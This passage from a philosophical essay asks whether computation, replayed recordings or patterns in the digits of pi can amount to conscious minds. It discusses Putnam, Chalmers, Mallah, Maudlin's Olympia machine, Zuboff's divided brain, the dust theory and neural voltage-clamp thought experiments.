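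Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, so his argument doesn't limit consciousness to living things. But he thinks such a system would be conscious because of its physical makeup, never because of its program.

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that Lerchner conflates several kinds of choice. In one of his examples, a changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth, the same music transformed, or a series of stock prices. They agree that nothing in the voltage favours one of these labels, and that no mind could depend on such a label. But scientists also choose which variables to study and where one component ends and another begins, and these choices can turn out to be wrong. If someone divides a circuit into the wrong parts, intervening on one part won't have the effect they predict. Nobody can refute a label this way, because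 renaming a voltage adds no new prediction about the circuit. Once the variables and the possible interventions are fixed, Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can determine the level of detail at which its organisation is best described.

They concede that the system doesn't choose its own boundaries, and that different theories of consciousness would use different criteria for the right level of detail. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a defence of Lerchner, takes up this point and argues that limiting the permitted abstractions still leaves abstractions, and that somebody has to decide which physical systems belong to the same class.

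That seems too strong. Somebody also has to decide which organs to classify as hearts, but animals had hearts, and those organs were similar, before anyone classified them. Lerchner's account of organisms raises a further difficulty for him. He says that no little reader inside the brain interprets its states, because the metabolism of the whole organism divides the world up directly. He may be right, but then one kind of physical system can have meaningful states without an outside interpreter. The dispute is then about which other kinds can, and the nature of symbols doesn't settle it.

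The two sides hardly disagree about the digits of pi. For Ma and Kanai, even a single matching run isn't enough, and a printed sequence is less than a run. Lerchner would add that the digits aren't symbols until somebody reads them.

### If every pattern is a mind

The remaining option, which is more defensible than one might expect, is to accept that any matching pattern is a mind, however strange the encoding. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a version of this view in the late 1990s, and Greg Egan based his novel *Permutation City* (1994) on another, which he called the dust theory.

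Suppose a computer takes twenty minutes to simulate ten minutes of a person's life. The simulated person doesn't notice, because every clock and thought in the simulation slows down equally. If the computer pauses for a year between two states, the person still doesn't notice, because the next state is the same as it would have been without the pause. In Egan's novel, a simulated man counts aloud while the computer spreads the work over distant machines and produces his states out of order, and his count sounds the same to him. Each state contains his memory of the previous number, so the order he experiences seems to come from the contents of the states rather than from when they occur.

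If the timing, place and order of the states don't matter, it is hard to see why the computer is still needed. The states could be events scattered through space and time like specks of dust, belonging together only because their contents fit. Putnam's argument implies that such events can be found almost anywhere under some encoding. Moravec accepted that any object contains every possible mind under some interpretation, a view on which the clock and the digits of pi both contain minds.

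Shuffling the states differs from slowing or pausing the computer because each state no longer produces the next. A simulator can ordinarily work out a later state of a brain only from an earlier one, so some process has to produce the states in sequence before anyone can show them in a random order. All the experience may have occurred in that first process. Saying that the shuffled version feels the same from within also assumes that it has experience, which is the point in dispute.

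A more damaging objection is that the theory undermines prediction. Somewhere in the dust there is a next state of your brain in which you go on reading. There is also one in which the page turns into a swarm of bees, and there are vastly more in which your surroundings dissolve into noise while you remain intact enough to be surprised. If all of these exist and count equally, you should expect chaos within the next second, but it doesn't happen. Stoica's argument about inconsistent minds is much the same, and it works better here because believers in the dust theory accept all the readings. Egan himself has made this objection, saying that our universe is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers, and that this is strong evidence against the pure form of the theory.

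The theory also undermines the reasons for believing it. Centuries of observation led people to think that brains go through states and that computers could copy those states. If most minds that remember such observations are accidental patterns with no such past, the memories are not evidence of anything.

If every possible torment already exists in the dust, neither kidnapping John Smith nor rescuing him changes how much torment exists. A believer could reply that people still have reason to care about the patterns near them. But under the theory, nearness and causal connection don't affect whether a pattern is a mind, and it would be strange for them to matter only in ethics.

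Some people who take these ideas seriously try to repair them by giving simple patterns more weight. One proposal, which the computer scientists Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed on internet mailing lists, uses the shortest program that picks out an experience from the world. A program L bits long contributes a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This makes prediction possible again, because "carry on under the same laws" takes far fewer bits than a list of the exact colours in a burst of noise, so orderly futures get most of the weight. Acts also have consequences again, because they can change an experience's weight, although how far that weight should affect what people care about is a separate question.

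Weighting by program length gives a sensible result for pi. Locating John Smith's three seconds in the digits takes so many bits that their weight is about 1 in 2 to the power of 2.9 × 10¹⁸. The clock gets a similarly tiny weight because it needs a table as long as the record. Encryption is more troublesome. If a 256-bit key counts towards the length, moving a simulation onto a homomorphic server cuts the weight of the person in it by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, so a torturer could make the crime negligible by encrypting the simulation. One could avoid this by letting a short program try every key until a brain appears. But that works only if running time doesn't affect the weight, and Aaronson's limit on the work done by an encoding was attractive because time did count. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing languages adds or removes at most a fixed number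 of bits, which is trivial beside 10¹⁸ but might not be beside 256.

Simplicity weighting is also an extra assumption. The dust theory seemed attractive because it needed only patterns, but the repaired version also needs a rule for how much each pattern counts. The rule gives more weight to whatever provides the shortest description of an experience. For John Smith's three seconds, that description probably relies on the laws his brain follows, and the program for pi carries out none of them.

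## Running an algorithm and printing its states

Putnam's pairing of a rock with an automaton covers only a single run. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that the pairing isn't reliable even for that run, because if the afternoon had been slightly warmer, the rock could have entered a state that Putnam never listed.

Chalmers therefore also requires a mapping from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton. For every combination of state and input that the rule covers, if the system were in a corresponding physical state and received a corresponding input, this would reliably cause it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the ones the rule prescribes.

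Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine has eight such combinations:

| State now | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state if u = 0 | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| Next state if u = 1 | 01 | 11 | 00 | 10 |

The run that appears in pi, 01, 10, 01, 10, uses only two of the table's eight entries. The chance of getting the whole rule right by filling in all eight at random is 1 in 65,536 (4⁸), compared with 1 in 256 for matching that one run. The gap is much wider for larger automata. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) considers an automaton with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, giving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys its rule below 1 in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰).

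Jacques Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, distinguishes a computation from a run of it. The computation is the whole rule, together with the variables it governs. A run is the sequence of states that a system implementing the computation goes through from a particular starting point. John Smith eating an apple and John Smith being tortured could be two runs of the same computation. A machine would contain his torture only if it implemented that computation and was going through the right run. A list of states can identify a run, but the list can exist even if nothing implements the computation.

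### Why a state needs separate parts

Chalmers found that his own requirement was still too easy to meet. If the two-bit machine's input stays at 0, a clock with a dial that stays wherever someone sets it can meet the requirement. One can pair the passing minutes with 01, 10, 01, 10 and so on when the dial is at 1, with 00 every minute when it is at 2, and with 11 every minute when it is at 3. Each state of the machine then corresponds to some condition of the clock and dial, and the right next state always follows.

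This trick, like the clock alone, fails when the input varies. A device with a dial and a list of its past inputs avoids this problem, as long as its outputs are right. Chalmers compares a program that answers 0 to every number with one that tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. With a dial and a list of inputs added, the simple program implements the complicated one by the definition so far, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

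This is why he requires the parts of a state to occupy separate regions of the physical system, as neurons do in a brain. Each part must also change according to the rule, given what the other parts are doing. A clock and a dial don't have thousands of regions that affect one another in this way.

Requiring separate regions doesn't exclude every fake, as Chalmers acknowledged. Mallah describes systems that copy all their information into every region. Suppose one notebook starts with x = 0 and another with y = 1. At each step, someone copies the contents of both notebooks, along with the new input, into each notebook. After one step with the input at 0, both notebooks contain "x = 0, y = 1, u = 0". A reader can work out from the first notebook that x should now be 1, and from the second that y should now be 0. The two regions give the correct decoded states, although nobody has run the machine.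 The notebooks double in length at every step, so this method is practical only for short runs.

Mallah's other example is a weighing scale with a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before. The pointer's position shows which weights are on the scale. Someone can treat each weight's presence or absence as a bit, label the pointer positions "prime" and "not prime", and claim that the scale tests numbers. Since they can label each bit however they like, even an empty scale can "compute" that 17 is prime.

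In both examples, the physical quantity that represents one part contains too much information, so the calculation can happen in the mapping. Mallah proposes two rules to prevent this. The quantity must not reveal the present values of the other parts, and it must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the part's own value implies. The rules allow a memory cell that holds y = 1, because it shows only that x and u differed one step earlier, but they exclude the notebooks and the pointer. Mallah admits that they also exclude some reasonable cases and adds exceptions, so the definition may need more work, though none of these changes helps a printed list qualify as a computation.

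### Three devices with the same output

The two-bit machine displays the value of x at each step. Kanai and Ma compare several devices that can produce the same display. One has two registers (small memory cells) that hold x and y, and a circuit that updates them by the rule. Another is a table that stores the right output for every possible input history. It needs 63 entries for six outputs, and it has to record its inputs to find the right entry. A third device replays one stored run, whatever its inputs are.

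If all three start at 01 and the input stays at 0, they display 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. We then make two changes, one at a time. The first sets the input to 1 for a single step, just after the second state. The second directly changes x from 0 to 1 at the third state. The table and the replay have no register for x, so there we change the third displayed value instead.

| What happens | Registers | Table | Replay |
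|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Input of 1 after the second state | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Third value changed to 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 |

In the registers, the changed input takes the machine from 10 to 00, where it stays. Changing x turns 01 into 11, and the machine stays there too, because swapping two 1s makes no difference. Either change affects everything that comes later. The table gives the right answers after the changed input, because it has an entry for that history, but changing one displayed value doesn't affect later ones. In the replay, neither change affects what follows.

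The table's record of past inputs affects what it displays later, so the table isn't completely inert. At the third state, changing the first recorded input from 0 to 1 makes the table display 1 from then on, just as if someone had changed x. But one step later, that entry helps to determine y, and x depends on the second recorded input, whereas the registers always hold x in the same place. Kanai and Ma conclude that a mapping from the table's contents to x and y comes from the interpreter, unless the table's own organisation supports it. Someone who thinks a mind requires only the right behaviour would still accept the table, but even they have no reason to accept the replay.

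### Interfering with pi

Suppose someone changes bit 79 of pi, so that the third pair in the match is 11 instead of 01. The two-bit machine would then stay at 11, but the next pair in pi would still be 10, and no later digit would change. The digits also have no input to change. By this test, they are no better than the replay.

A longer match would not simulate the brain either. If someone took the stretch of digits that describes three seconds of John Smith's brain and changed one neuron from "firing" to "silent" in the first millisecond, the digits for the second millisecond would still describe its neighbours as if it had fired.

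Mallah argues against supplying the missing responses from outside. He imagines two rows of switches, one for an input and one for an output. The output row happens to show the right answer for the actual input. A man called Bob would set it correctly for any other input if he came by, but he won't. Mallah denies that the switches compute the answer, because the same reasoning would apply to any bits anywhere. Likewise, an engineer who might come and correct the rest of pi after someone altered a digit wouldn't supply the missing responses.

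In the program that prints the digits of pi, by contrast, changing a working state does change the later ones. In the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …, the running total after four terms is about 2.90. Adding 1 to it makes the next total 4.34 instead of 3.34. Every later total is also 1 too high, so the program converges on 4.14159… instead of pi. The program's states are therefore causally linked, and it implements a computation in the strict sense, although the computation is arithmetic.

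A program's output tells us little about what is going on inside it. Someone could write a program that computes pi by simulating, in detail, the brain of a mathematician working out the digits by hand. It would print the same digits as any other pi program. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain has experiences, this program would contain a subject from the first digit onwards, even if its output never described one. The fact that a program computes pi is therefore a poor reason to deny that it contains a mind.

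### Several computations at once

A machine can also implement a computation that nobody designed it for. When the input is 0, the two-bit machine swaps its bits, which doesn't change whether they match. When the input is 1, it also flips one of them, so matching bits become different and different bits become matching. Anyone who builds this machine has therefore also built a switch, with "matching" and "different" as its two positions, that flips whenever its input is 1.

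Under most ways of grouping states, the present group and the input don't determine the next group. Suppose we group states by the value of x alone. When the input is 0, the state 00 leads to 00 and the state 01 leads to 10. Both start with x = 0, but the first leads to x = 0 and the second to x = 1. Kanai and Ma count a grouping as the system's own only if the present group, together with the input and any interference, determines the next.

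Chalmers accepts that one system can implement many computations. The machine on his desk, for example, is running a text editor and a clock program. He sees no threat to objectivity in this, as long as most systems still fail to implement most computations. But Oron Shagrir argues that if the right computation is enough for a mind, a system that implements several computations might have several minds at once, and that such cases undermine the claim that computation is sufficient. These cases are strange, but it is less clear that they refute the claim, since a strict definition of implementation allows far fewer extra minds than Putnam's did.

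An ordinary pi program would have enough memory to implement John Smith's brain alongside its arithmetic. A program without input repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier state, so a pi program needs a new state for every digit it prints. To reach the expected position of the three-second match, it would need at least 2.9 × 10¹⁸ bits of working memory, about 3,000 times what asr allowed for a single brain state.

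The claim that the program implements John Smith's brain requires a mapping from the program's working memory to his neurons and synapses. The mapping must stay the same throughout the run, assign each neuron its own part of that memory, and leave the computation to the program. It must also correctly predict the effects of interference, including in situations that never arise in the actual run. If someone changed the part representing one neuron, the parts representing its neighbours would have to change as the real neighbours would.

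The program takes no input, which complicates the test but doesn't prevent it. Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, and notes that their brains would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Similarly, one could alter whatever part of the program's memory supposedly plays the role of John Smith's senses, and see whether the rest responded as his brain would.

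The series program is unlikely to pass, because it amounts to a clock and a dial. The number it divides by goes up by 2 at every step, like a clock. Anything that someone adds to the running total stays added, like the setting of a dial, and has no effect on the divisor. Under the loose definition, the program would therefore count as performing every computation that takes no input. Under the strict one, it performs very little beyond the arithmetic, because its memory has nothing like neurons, each of whose effects depends on what the others are doing. Record-setting pi programs are more complicated, and nobody has proved that they don't carry out a brain's computation, but there is no reason to expect that they do.

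### Views on which no program would be enough

Some philosophers and scientists think that the simulated mathematician would feel nothing either, however strictly the computer implemented the simulation. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He still thought that some machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. In a passage that *From Maps to Metabolism* quotes, he requires "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". According to this view, called biological naturalism, neither the digits of pi nor the program contains a subject, and that would be true even if the programmer had set out to simulate John Smith.

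Harnad (2012) similarly argues in *The causal topography of cognition* that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. Chalmers had already replied to objections of this kind. He agrees that some properties depend on more than the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern as one in the air without flying, and a metal copy of a stomach wouldn't digest anything. But he argues that experience depends only on this pattern.

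If replacing neurons with silicon chips that did the same job changed a person's experiences, a gradual replacement would include two stages that differed in less than a tenth of the system but produced different experiences. The silicon version of that part could be installed beside the neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn the person's experience of red into one of blue, but they would never notice, because everything they were disposed to think, say or do would stay the same. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept.

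Mallah defends computationalism but rejects this argument. He imagines removing parts of a brain one at a time and feeding the rest the signals the missing parts would have sent. What remains works as before, so the person never notices a change, yet in the end hardly any brain is left to have experiences. Failing to notice a change therefore doesn't prove that nothing has changed. This seems right. It leaves Searle's position open but doesn't support it, and Kanai and Ma reasonably ask anyone who holds that position to specify what living tissue does that nothing else could do.

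Integrated information theory implies a similar conclusion about digital computers, but for a different reason. It measures consciousness by Φ, which depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* describes three small circuits that each give a signal after counting eight 1s and go through matching sequences of overall states. Two are integrated wholes, though one has a higher Φ than the other. The third splits into two smaller systems and has a Φ of zero as a whole.

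Chalmers has asked why the theory rules out ordinary computers, since they can run programs with the kind of structure that the theory associates with consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* answers that even a simulated structure has its effects through the hardware, such as a processor that handles one instruction after another, so Φ is low at every level of description. If that is correct, Φ is about as low in a computer that simulates John Smith as in one that prints pi. A machine with more interconnected hardware might have experiences while it computed pi, but we could learn nothing about them from the digits.

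Kanai and Ma reply that this verdict depends on two assumptions. One is that the units of analysis are pieces of hardware, when they could be combinations of pieces. The other is that a system can be conscious at only one level of description. Without the second assumption, a simulation could have experiences at its own level, whatever was true of the circuits running it. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have disproved that assumption.

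*From Maps to Metabolism* ties experience to life. A living thing keeps producing and repairing its own parts, so it has something at stake in what happens to it. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal has to keep itself alive, and it would matter even if no one were there to interpret it. Computers, by contrast, rely on people to build and repair them. The paper proposes a test of physical identity, under which a system has experiences only if it *is* the relevant physical process. By that test, a perfect simulation of John Smith's brain, metabolism included, would have no more experience than the digits do. An artificial system that really maintained itself might pass.

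Since no two brains are exactly alike, physical identity has to mean being the same kind of process, and the account then needs a reason for choosing metabolism as the kind that counts. Having something at stake is a plausible reason, but a single cell also maintains itself, so either cells have experiences or metabolism isn't enough. The paper also relies on mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which it presents as proof that self-production is all or nothing and that adding mechanical parts can never achieve it. Even if they are right, their work would distinguish living things from machines without showing that only living things have experiences.

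*From Maps to Metabolism* also discusses Ron Chrisley's position, which falls between these views and computational functionalism. He compares computation to a McLaren in a Grand Prix. The car can't win without a driver and a pit crew, but it can be an essential part of a winning combination. Computation might likewise be an essential part of what makes some systems conscious. If so, even the program that simulates a mathematician would produce a subject only in a machine that supplied whatever else experience requires.

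## Replays and branches that are never used

The tests in the previous section depend on what a system would have done in other circumstances, but a person's toothache seems to depend only on what is actually happening in their nervous system. If only actual events matter, a recording or a stretch of the digits of pi might fail those tests and still contain a subject of experience.

Some thought experiments start with a brain that certainly has experiences, then cut the causal links between its parts while keeping every state the same. Others start with a machine that goes through the right states in the wrong way, and give it the right responses by adding equipment that never moves.

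### Taking a brain apart

Zuboff (1981), in *The Story of a Brain*, tells of a young man whose body is rotting except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain to a nutrient bath and use electrodes to produce the firing patterns that go with pleasant experiences. They all believe that experience depends on the pattern of firing, so the loss of his body doesn't worry them.

One night a drunken watchman puts his arm in the bath and splits the brain in two. The friends consider connecting the halves with wires, but wires would delay the impulses that cross between them and garble the pattern, and so would radio. One of them then suggests fitting each half with a cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other half, at the right moments. Nothing then has to cross the gap, so each half can have its own laboratory.

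A colleague called Cassander worries that they are giving up something essential. The wires would already have removed the closeness of the two halves, and the cartridges also remove the causal connection between them. The others answer that neither half can detect where its impulses come from, and that a mouth attached to the brain would report the same pleasures as before. The group keeps dividing the brain, and ten centuries later every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and keeper.

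A keeper called Spoilar has just replaced his worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type, which everyone considers harmless. When another keeper's bath breaks, Spoilar realises that his neuron could stand in for the missing one without being moved, because nobody thinks position matters. One neuron of each type, firing again and again, would therefore be enough for every experience. But a neuron has no record of how often it has fired or in what order, so a single firing of each type should be enough too. The word "pattern" then loses its meaning, since the same few firings would count as every experience at once.

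The friends seem to have gone wrong when they introduced the cartridges. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that while two neurons are connected, it can be true that the second would not have fired if the first hadn't. Once a cartridge feeds the second neuron, that neuron fires whatever the first one does. Computational functionalists don't have to accept the later stages of the story, because the pattern they care about includes these dependencies. Cassander can now say which condition the friends dropped, but he still needs a reason to think that experience requires it.

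### Forcing a brain to repeat itself

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuild Zuboff's story from techniques that neuroscientists already use on a small scale. A participant sees a green light and presses a button when she becomes aware of it. Meanwhile, equipment records every action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, in every neuron of her brain. The largest electrode array at the time had 65,536 channels, so this is far beyond present technology. The experimenters then do three things:

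- **Step 1: replay.** An electrode in each neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides any input from other neurons. This is a voltage clamp, a common laboratory method for single cells. The participant presses the button again, because the recording also drives the neurons that control her finger.
- **Step 2: disconnection.** Light blocks every synapse in her brain. The neurons fire exactly as before, since the electrodes already controlled them.
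- **Step 3: separation.** Surgeons cut out her visual cortex, the region that processes what she sees. At first they leave it in place, and then they take it away. The recording continues to drive both pieces.

At each step, the question is whether she sees green. Anyone who says she doesn't in step 1 has to accept that identical firing can occur with and without the experience, so firing alone doesn't cause it. Anyone who thinks the experience ends in step 2 has to explain why blocking the synapses matters when they had no effect on the firing. In step 3, someone might say the experience survives the cut but not the removal. Then the distance between neurons matters, and one might wonder whether large brains are less conscious than small ones. Anyone who thinks she sees green at every step can't object to further cuts, and has to accept a conscious subject made of scattered neurons.

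Gidon and colleagues also work out what the main theories of consciousness imply:

| Theory | What experience depends on | When the experience ends |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | Never |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Never, if feedback matters only because of the firing it causes |
| Global workspace | Broadcasting information across the brain | Not necessarily at any step |
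| Higher-order theories | The brain's processing of its own mental states | Not necessarily at any step |
| Field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | Possibly step 3 |
| Integrated information | Possible causes and effects among neurons | Step 1 |
| Searle's biological naturalism | Causal powers of living tissue | Unclear |

Their own theory, which ties consciousness to a process that combines two streams of input inside certain neurons, doesn't settle the matter either. They suspect that a requirement for causal links would be added to a theory only to avoid scattered minds. That seems unfair to some theories. Broadcasting information normally means that one part of the brain affects others, so a supporter of global workspace theory can say that the replay reproduces the firing that goes with broadcasting without broadcasting anything.

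The comparison with other organs is harder to answer. If electrodes replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood, even though no cell was triggering its neighbours. A brain might differ because pumping depends only on what the cells do to the blood, while thinking may depend on what the cells do to one another. Two recorded voices can reproduce an argument word for word, but neither is replying to the other. This shows that some processes require causal links between their parts, but not that experience is one of them.

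Asking the participant wouldn't help, because the recording also controls her answer. Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might offer some evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already produce visual experiences in blind people. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then past some point, adding electrodes to control more of the brain should make vision worse.

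In both the replay and the digits of pi, no state produces the next in the way a brain's states do. But the replay, unlike the pi program, repeats a process that was conscious the first time, in the same living neurons and with the same voltages. So someone who thinks the participant sees green during the replay because her neurons are active in the right way has no reason to think there is a conscious subject in the digits of pi.

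### The case against counterfactuals

The idea that only actual events matter can be turned into an argument against counterfactual tests:

1. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period.
2. A part that stays idle throughout and has no effect on the rest is not involved in that activity.
3. So adding or removing such a part can't change what the system experiences.
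4. But adding or removing such a part can change whether the system implements a computation.
5. So having an experience can't simply be a matter of implementing a computation.

Maudlin supports the first premise by pointing out that stimulating part of a brain causes a pain or a visual experience at the time of the stimulation. He also imagines recording every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions and getting exactly the same activity. Researchers would surely conclude that the person had the same experience both times. They wouldn't change their minds if they learned that, between the recordings, somebody had cut a connection that played no part in the activity on either occasion.

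For the second premise, he uses a pinball machine. If the ball always starts in the same place at the same speed, it always follows the same path. Removing a pin that the ball never touches changes what would have happened after a different start, but the ball's path and the forces on it stay the same.

The fourth premise is the surprising one. Maudlin designed a machine to show that having all the right responses doesn't require doing anything much more complicated than a replay, though it seems natural to think it does.

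### Olympia

He starts with a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. Its next step depends on its present state and the symbol it reads. This machine, Klara, could be made of clockwork as large as the solar system, and her tape is a row of water troughs that can be full or empty. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape gives her a toothache.

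Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during that run. Where she visits the same trough twice, he adds a second one to the row and joins the two with a pipe. He then replaces Klara with an arm that travels along the row once, filling and emptying troughs as she would have. The arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so nobody would say it runs her program.

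The finished machine, Olympia, also has a float in each trough. If the water level differs from the level during Klara's run, the float moves and pulls a chain. The chain releases a copy of Klara that a block of wood has been holding at that point in the program, and the copy takes over from the arm. Olympia therefore responds correctly to every possible tape. But on the original tape, no float moves and no chain tightens, so the copies of Klara, whose gears needn't even touch, stand still.

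A small Olympia could imitate Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine. A motorised pen would write the pairs 01, 10, 01, 10, 01, 10 in turn into two memory cells. Before each pair, a catch checks whether the present bits and the input match the recorded run, in which the input was always 0. If either differs, the catch stops the pen and releases a copy of the real machine, which reads the cells and continues by the rule. The small Olympia therefore responds to both changes from the previous section exactly as the registers did, but if nobody interferes, the pen only writes out a list.

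If running the right program is enough for a toothache, the full-size Olympia has one. Without the copies, the arm doesn't have one, because it computes nothing significant. Yet the arm does exactly the same thing in both cases. Maudlin strengthens the objection by imagining a thin piece of metal hung between the stationary gears of each copy, so that the gears would jam if anything released them. Olympia would then no longer have the right responses, and her toothache would have to stop because of an object that never touches anything. Similarly, if the chains rusted, the toothache would have to stop as soon as they became too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing ever pulls on them.

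A computational functionalist could deny that experience depends only on activity, but Maudlin points out that functionalists often rely on a similar intuition when they argue that silicon chips could replace neurons without affecting the mind. If an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, it is hard to be confident that replacing neurons with chips would leave the mind unchanged.

He concludes that running a program isn't enough for a mind, though it may still be necessary. In his view, Olympia lacks the right active causal connections during the run. Anyone who accepts this has more reason than before to exclude the digits of pi, because the digits have neither the responses nor the connections. He objects to one definition of what a recording lacks, but his argument doesn't support the idea that recordings have experiences.

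### The film of a mind

Bruno Marchal independently found a similar problem in 1988. Standish (2018) explains Marchal's argument in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. The argument starts with an artificial brain made of units set in a glass plate. The units exchange signals as light, so a camera can film them during a conscious experience. Marchal then cuts some of the links between the units and projects the film back onto the plate, so that each unit receives the light it would have received through the cut links.

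Once every link is gone, the plate appears to contribute nothing, so he removes it and leaves the projected film. The light is unnecessary too, and switching it off leaves only a strip of film running through a projector. Since motion is relative, a film moving past a still observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a still film, so if the film had experiences, they would depend on whether somebody was walking past it.

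The conclusion is absurd, but the argument removes active parts as well as idle ones. The units in the plate still respond to the projected light, so removing the plate ends a good deal of physical activity. Someone who thinks this activity matters can reject the argument at that step. Standish worries instead that the film exists only because the artificial brain ran beforehand. He thinks the experience belongs to that first run, and that showing the film doesn't produce it again at a later time and place.

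Standish also considers whether the copies of Klara in Olympia are really idle. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, events that could have gone differently do go differently in other branches of reality, so the copies would be running in some of those branches. But a copy running in another branch has no more influence on the arm here than a motionless one does, and it isn't clear why its activity should give anyone a toothache here. Standish doesn't think this saves the ordinary combination of computationalism and materialism, since he argues that in such a universe the underlying matter has no role in explaining what people experience.

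### Deleting the unused branches

Maudlin adds idle machinery to a replay, whereas Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, removes unused parts from a working machine. He imagines a robot whose program is detailed enough, by Chalmers's standards, to give it experiences. The robot looks at a red square for a fixed period and keeps reporting the colour. Bishop then deletes, one at a time, the paths the program could have taken but doesn't, until only one path is left.

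If counterfactuals matter, the robot's experience of red must fade or stop at some point in the series. But each version is made by deleting only instructions that the one before would not have carried out, and Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what the robot sees. Chalmers objected that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the last one runs like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a robot whose camera has broken, so that its memory always contains an image of a red square. This robot would also report red whatever was in front of it, but the broken camera wouldn't take away its experience.

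That reply is less convincing than the example of the deleted paths. The robot with the broken camera no longer responds to the outside world, but the rest of its program still responds to the image in its memory. If that image were changed to a blue square, the robot would report blue, whereas the robot with the deleted paths would not.

The deletions are easy to carry out on the two-bit machine, because the run that appears in pi leaves most of its table unused:

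| State | Entry for u = 0 | Entry for u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | never used | never used |
| 01 | go to 10 | never used |
| 10 | go to 01 | never used |
| 11 | never used | never used |

Deleting the six unused entries leaves a machine that can do only one thing, but it isn't a replay, because state 01 still causes 10 and 10 still causes 01. So even if Bishop is right that the deletions don't affect experience, they don't remove the causal links between the states that occur.

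This matters because Bishop wants to draw the much stronger conclusion that if the original robot has experiences, so does every ordinary object. He infers this because his final robot gets its states from Putnam's mapping, so a rock or a counter could supply them. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, presents his case as a dilemma. If computation needs no causal links, or only weak ones, Putnam's and Searle's arguments make it too dependent on observers to explain experience. The deletions are meant to deal with the stronger, causal notion. But deleting unused paths doesn't turn a working robot into a rock. That takes a further step, replacing all the activity in the robot's circuits with different activity and a mapping. Someone who thinks experience depends on what actually happens can accept every deletion and reject that step.

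### A clamp that injects no current

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) found a way to remove the alternatives without deleting anything. They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and a ring of five neurons, each of which receives signals from the three before it. Green light activates both input nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one node and makes only one neuron fire.

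They recorded the voltage in each neuron during the response to green, then used a simulated voltage clamp to replay it. The clamp measures the neuron's voltage, compares it with the recording, and injects just enough current to correct any difference. With no light, it supplied exactly the current that the input nodes would have supplied. With red light, it supplied the current of the one missing node. In both cases, all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

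When the light really was green, every neuron's activity already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current. The neurons affected one another as usual and went through the same states as they would have with the clamp off. But the clamp would have forced them to respond as if the light were green, whatever its colour. Gidon and colleagues call such a device a counterfactual eraser. If experience depends on a computation with alternative paths, switching on the clamp should change or abolish the experience of green, even though the clamp has no effect on the brain.

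The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar thought experiment in 1969 to ask about responsibility. Jones intends to do something wrong, and an implant in his brain will force him to do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the implant never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Most people would probably also say that Jones was conscious at the time, but a functionalist has to explain why the implant didn't interfere with his consciousness.

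The simulation shows precisely how a device can remove every alternative to the neurons' actual activity without changing that activity. It provides no evidence about whether five neurons, or any number of simulated ones, feel anything. Gidon and colleagues use the response to green as a stand-in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for experience, and invite readers to substitute their own.

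Their paradox also requires the clamp to count as part of the system that does the computing. They argue that it does, because it changes how the system would respond to red light. But something outside a system can change its responses. A glass in a padded box won't break if somebody drops the box, though the glass is as fragile as ever. Similarly, a functionalist can say that the neurons still carry out their computation and that the clamp could interfere but doesn't. Gidon and colleagues accept a similar point about spectacles that turn every colour green. The spectacles also prevent the brain from responding to red, but they leave the computation behind the experience of green intact. They think the clamp is different because it controls the neurons that do the computing. That is a real difference, but it doesn't obviously make the clamp part of the computation.

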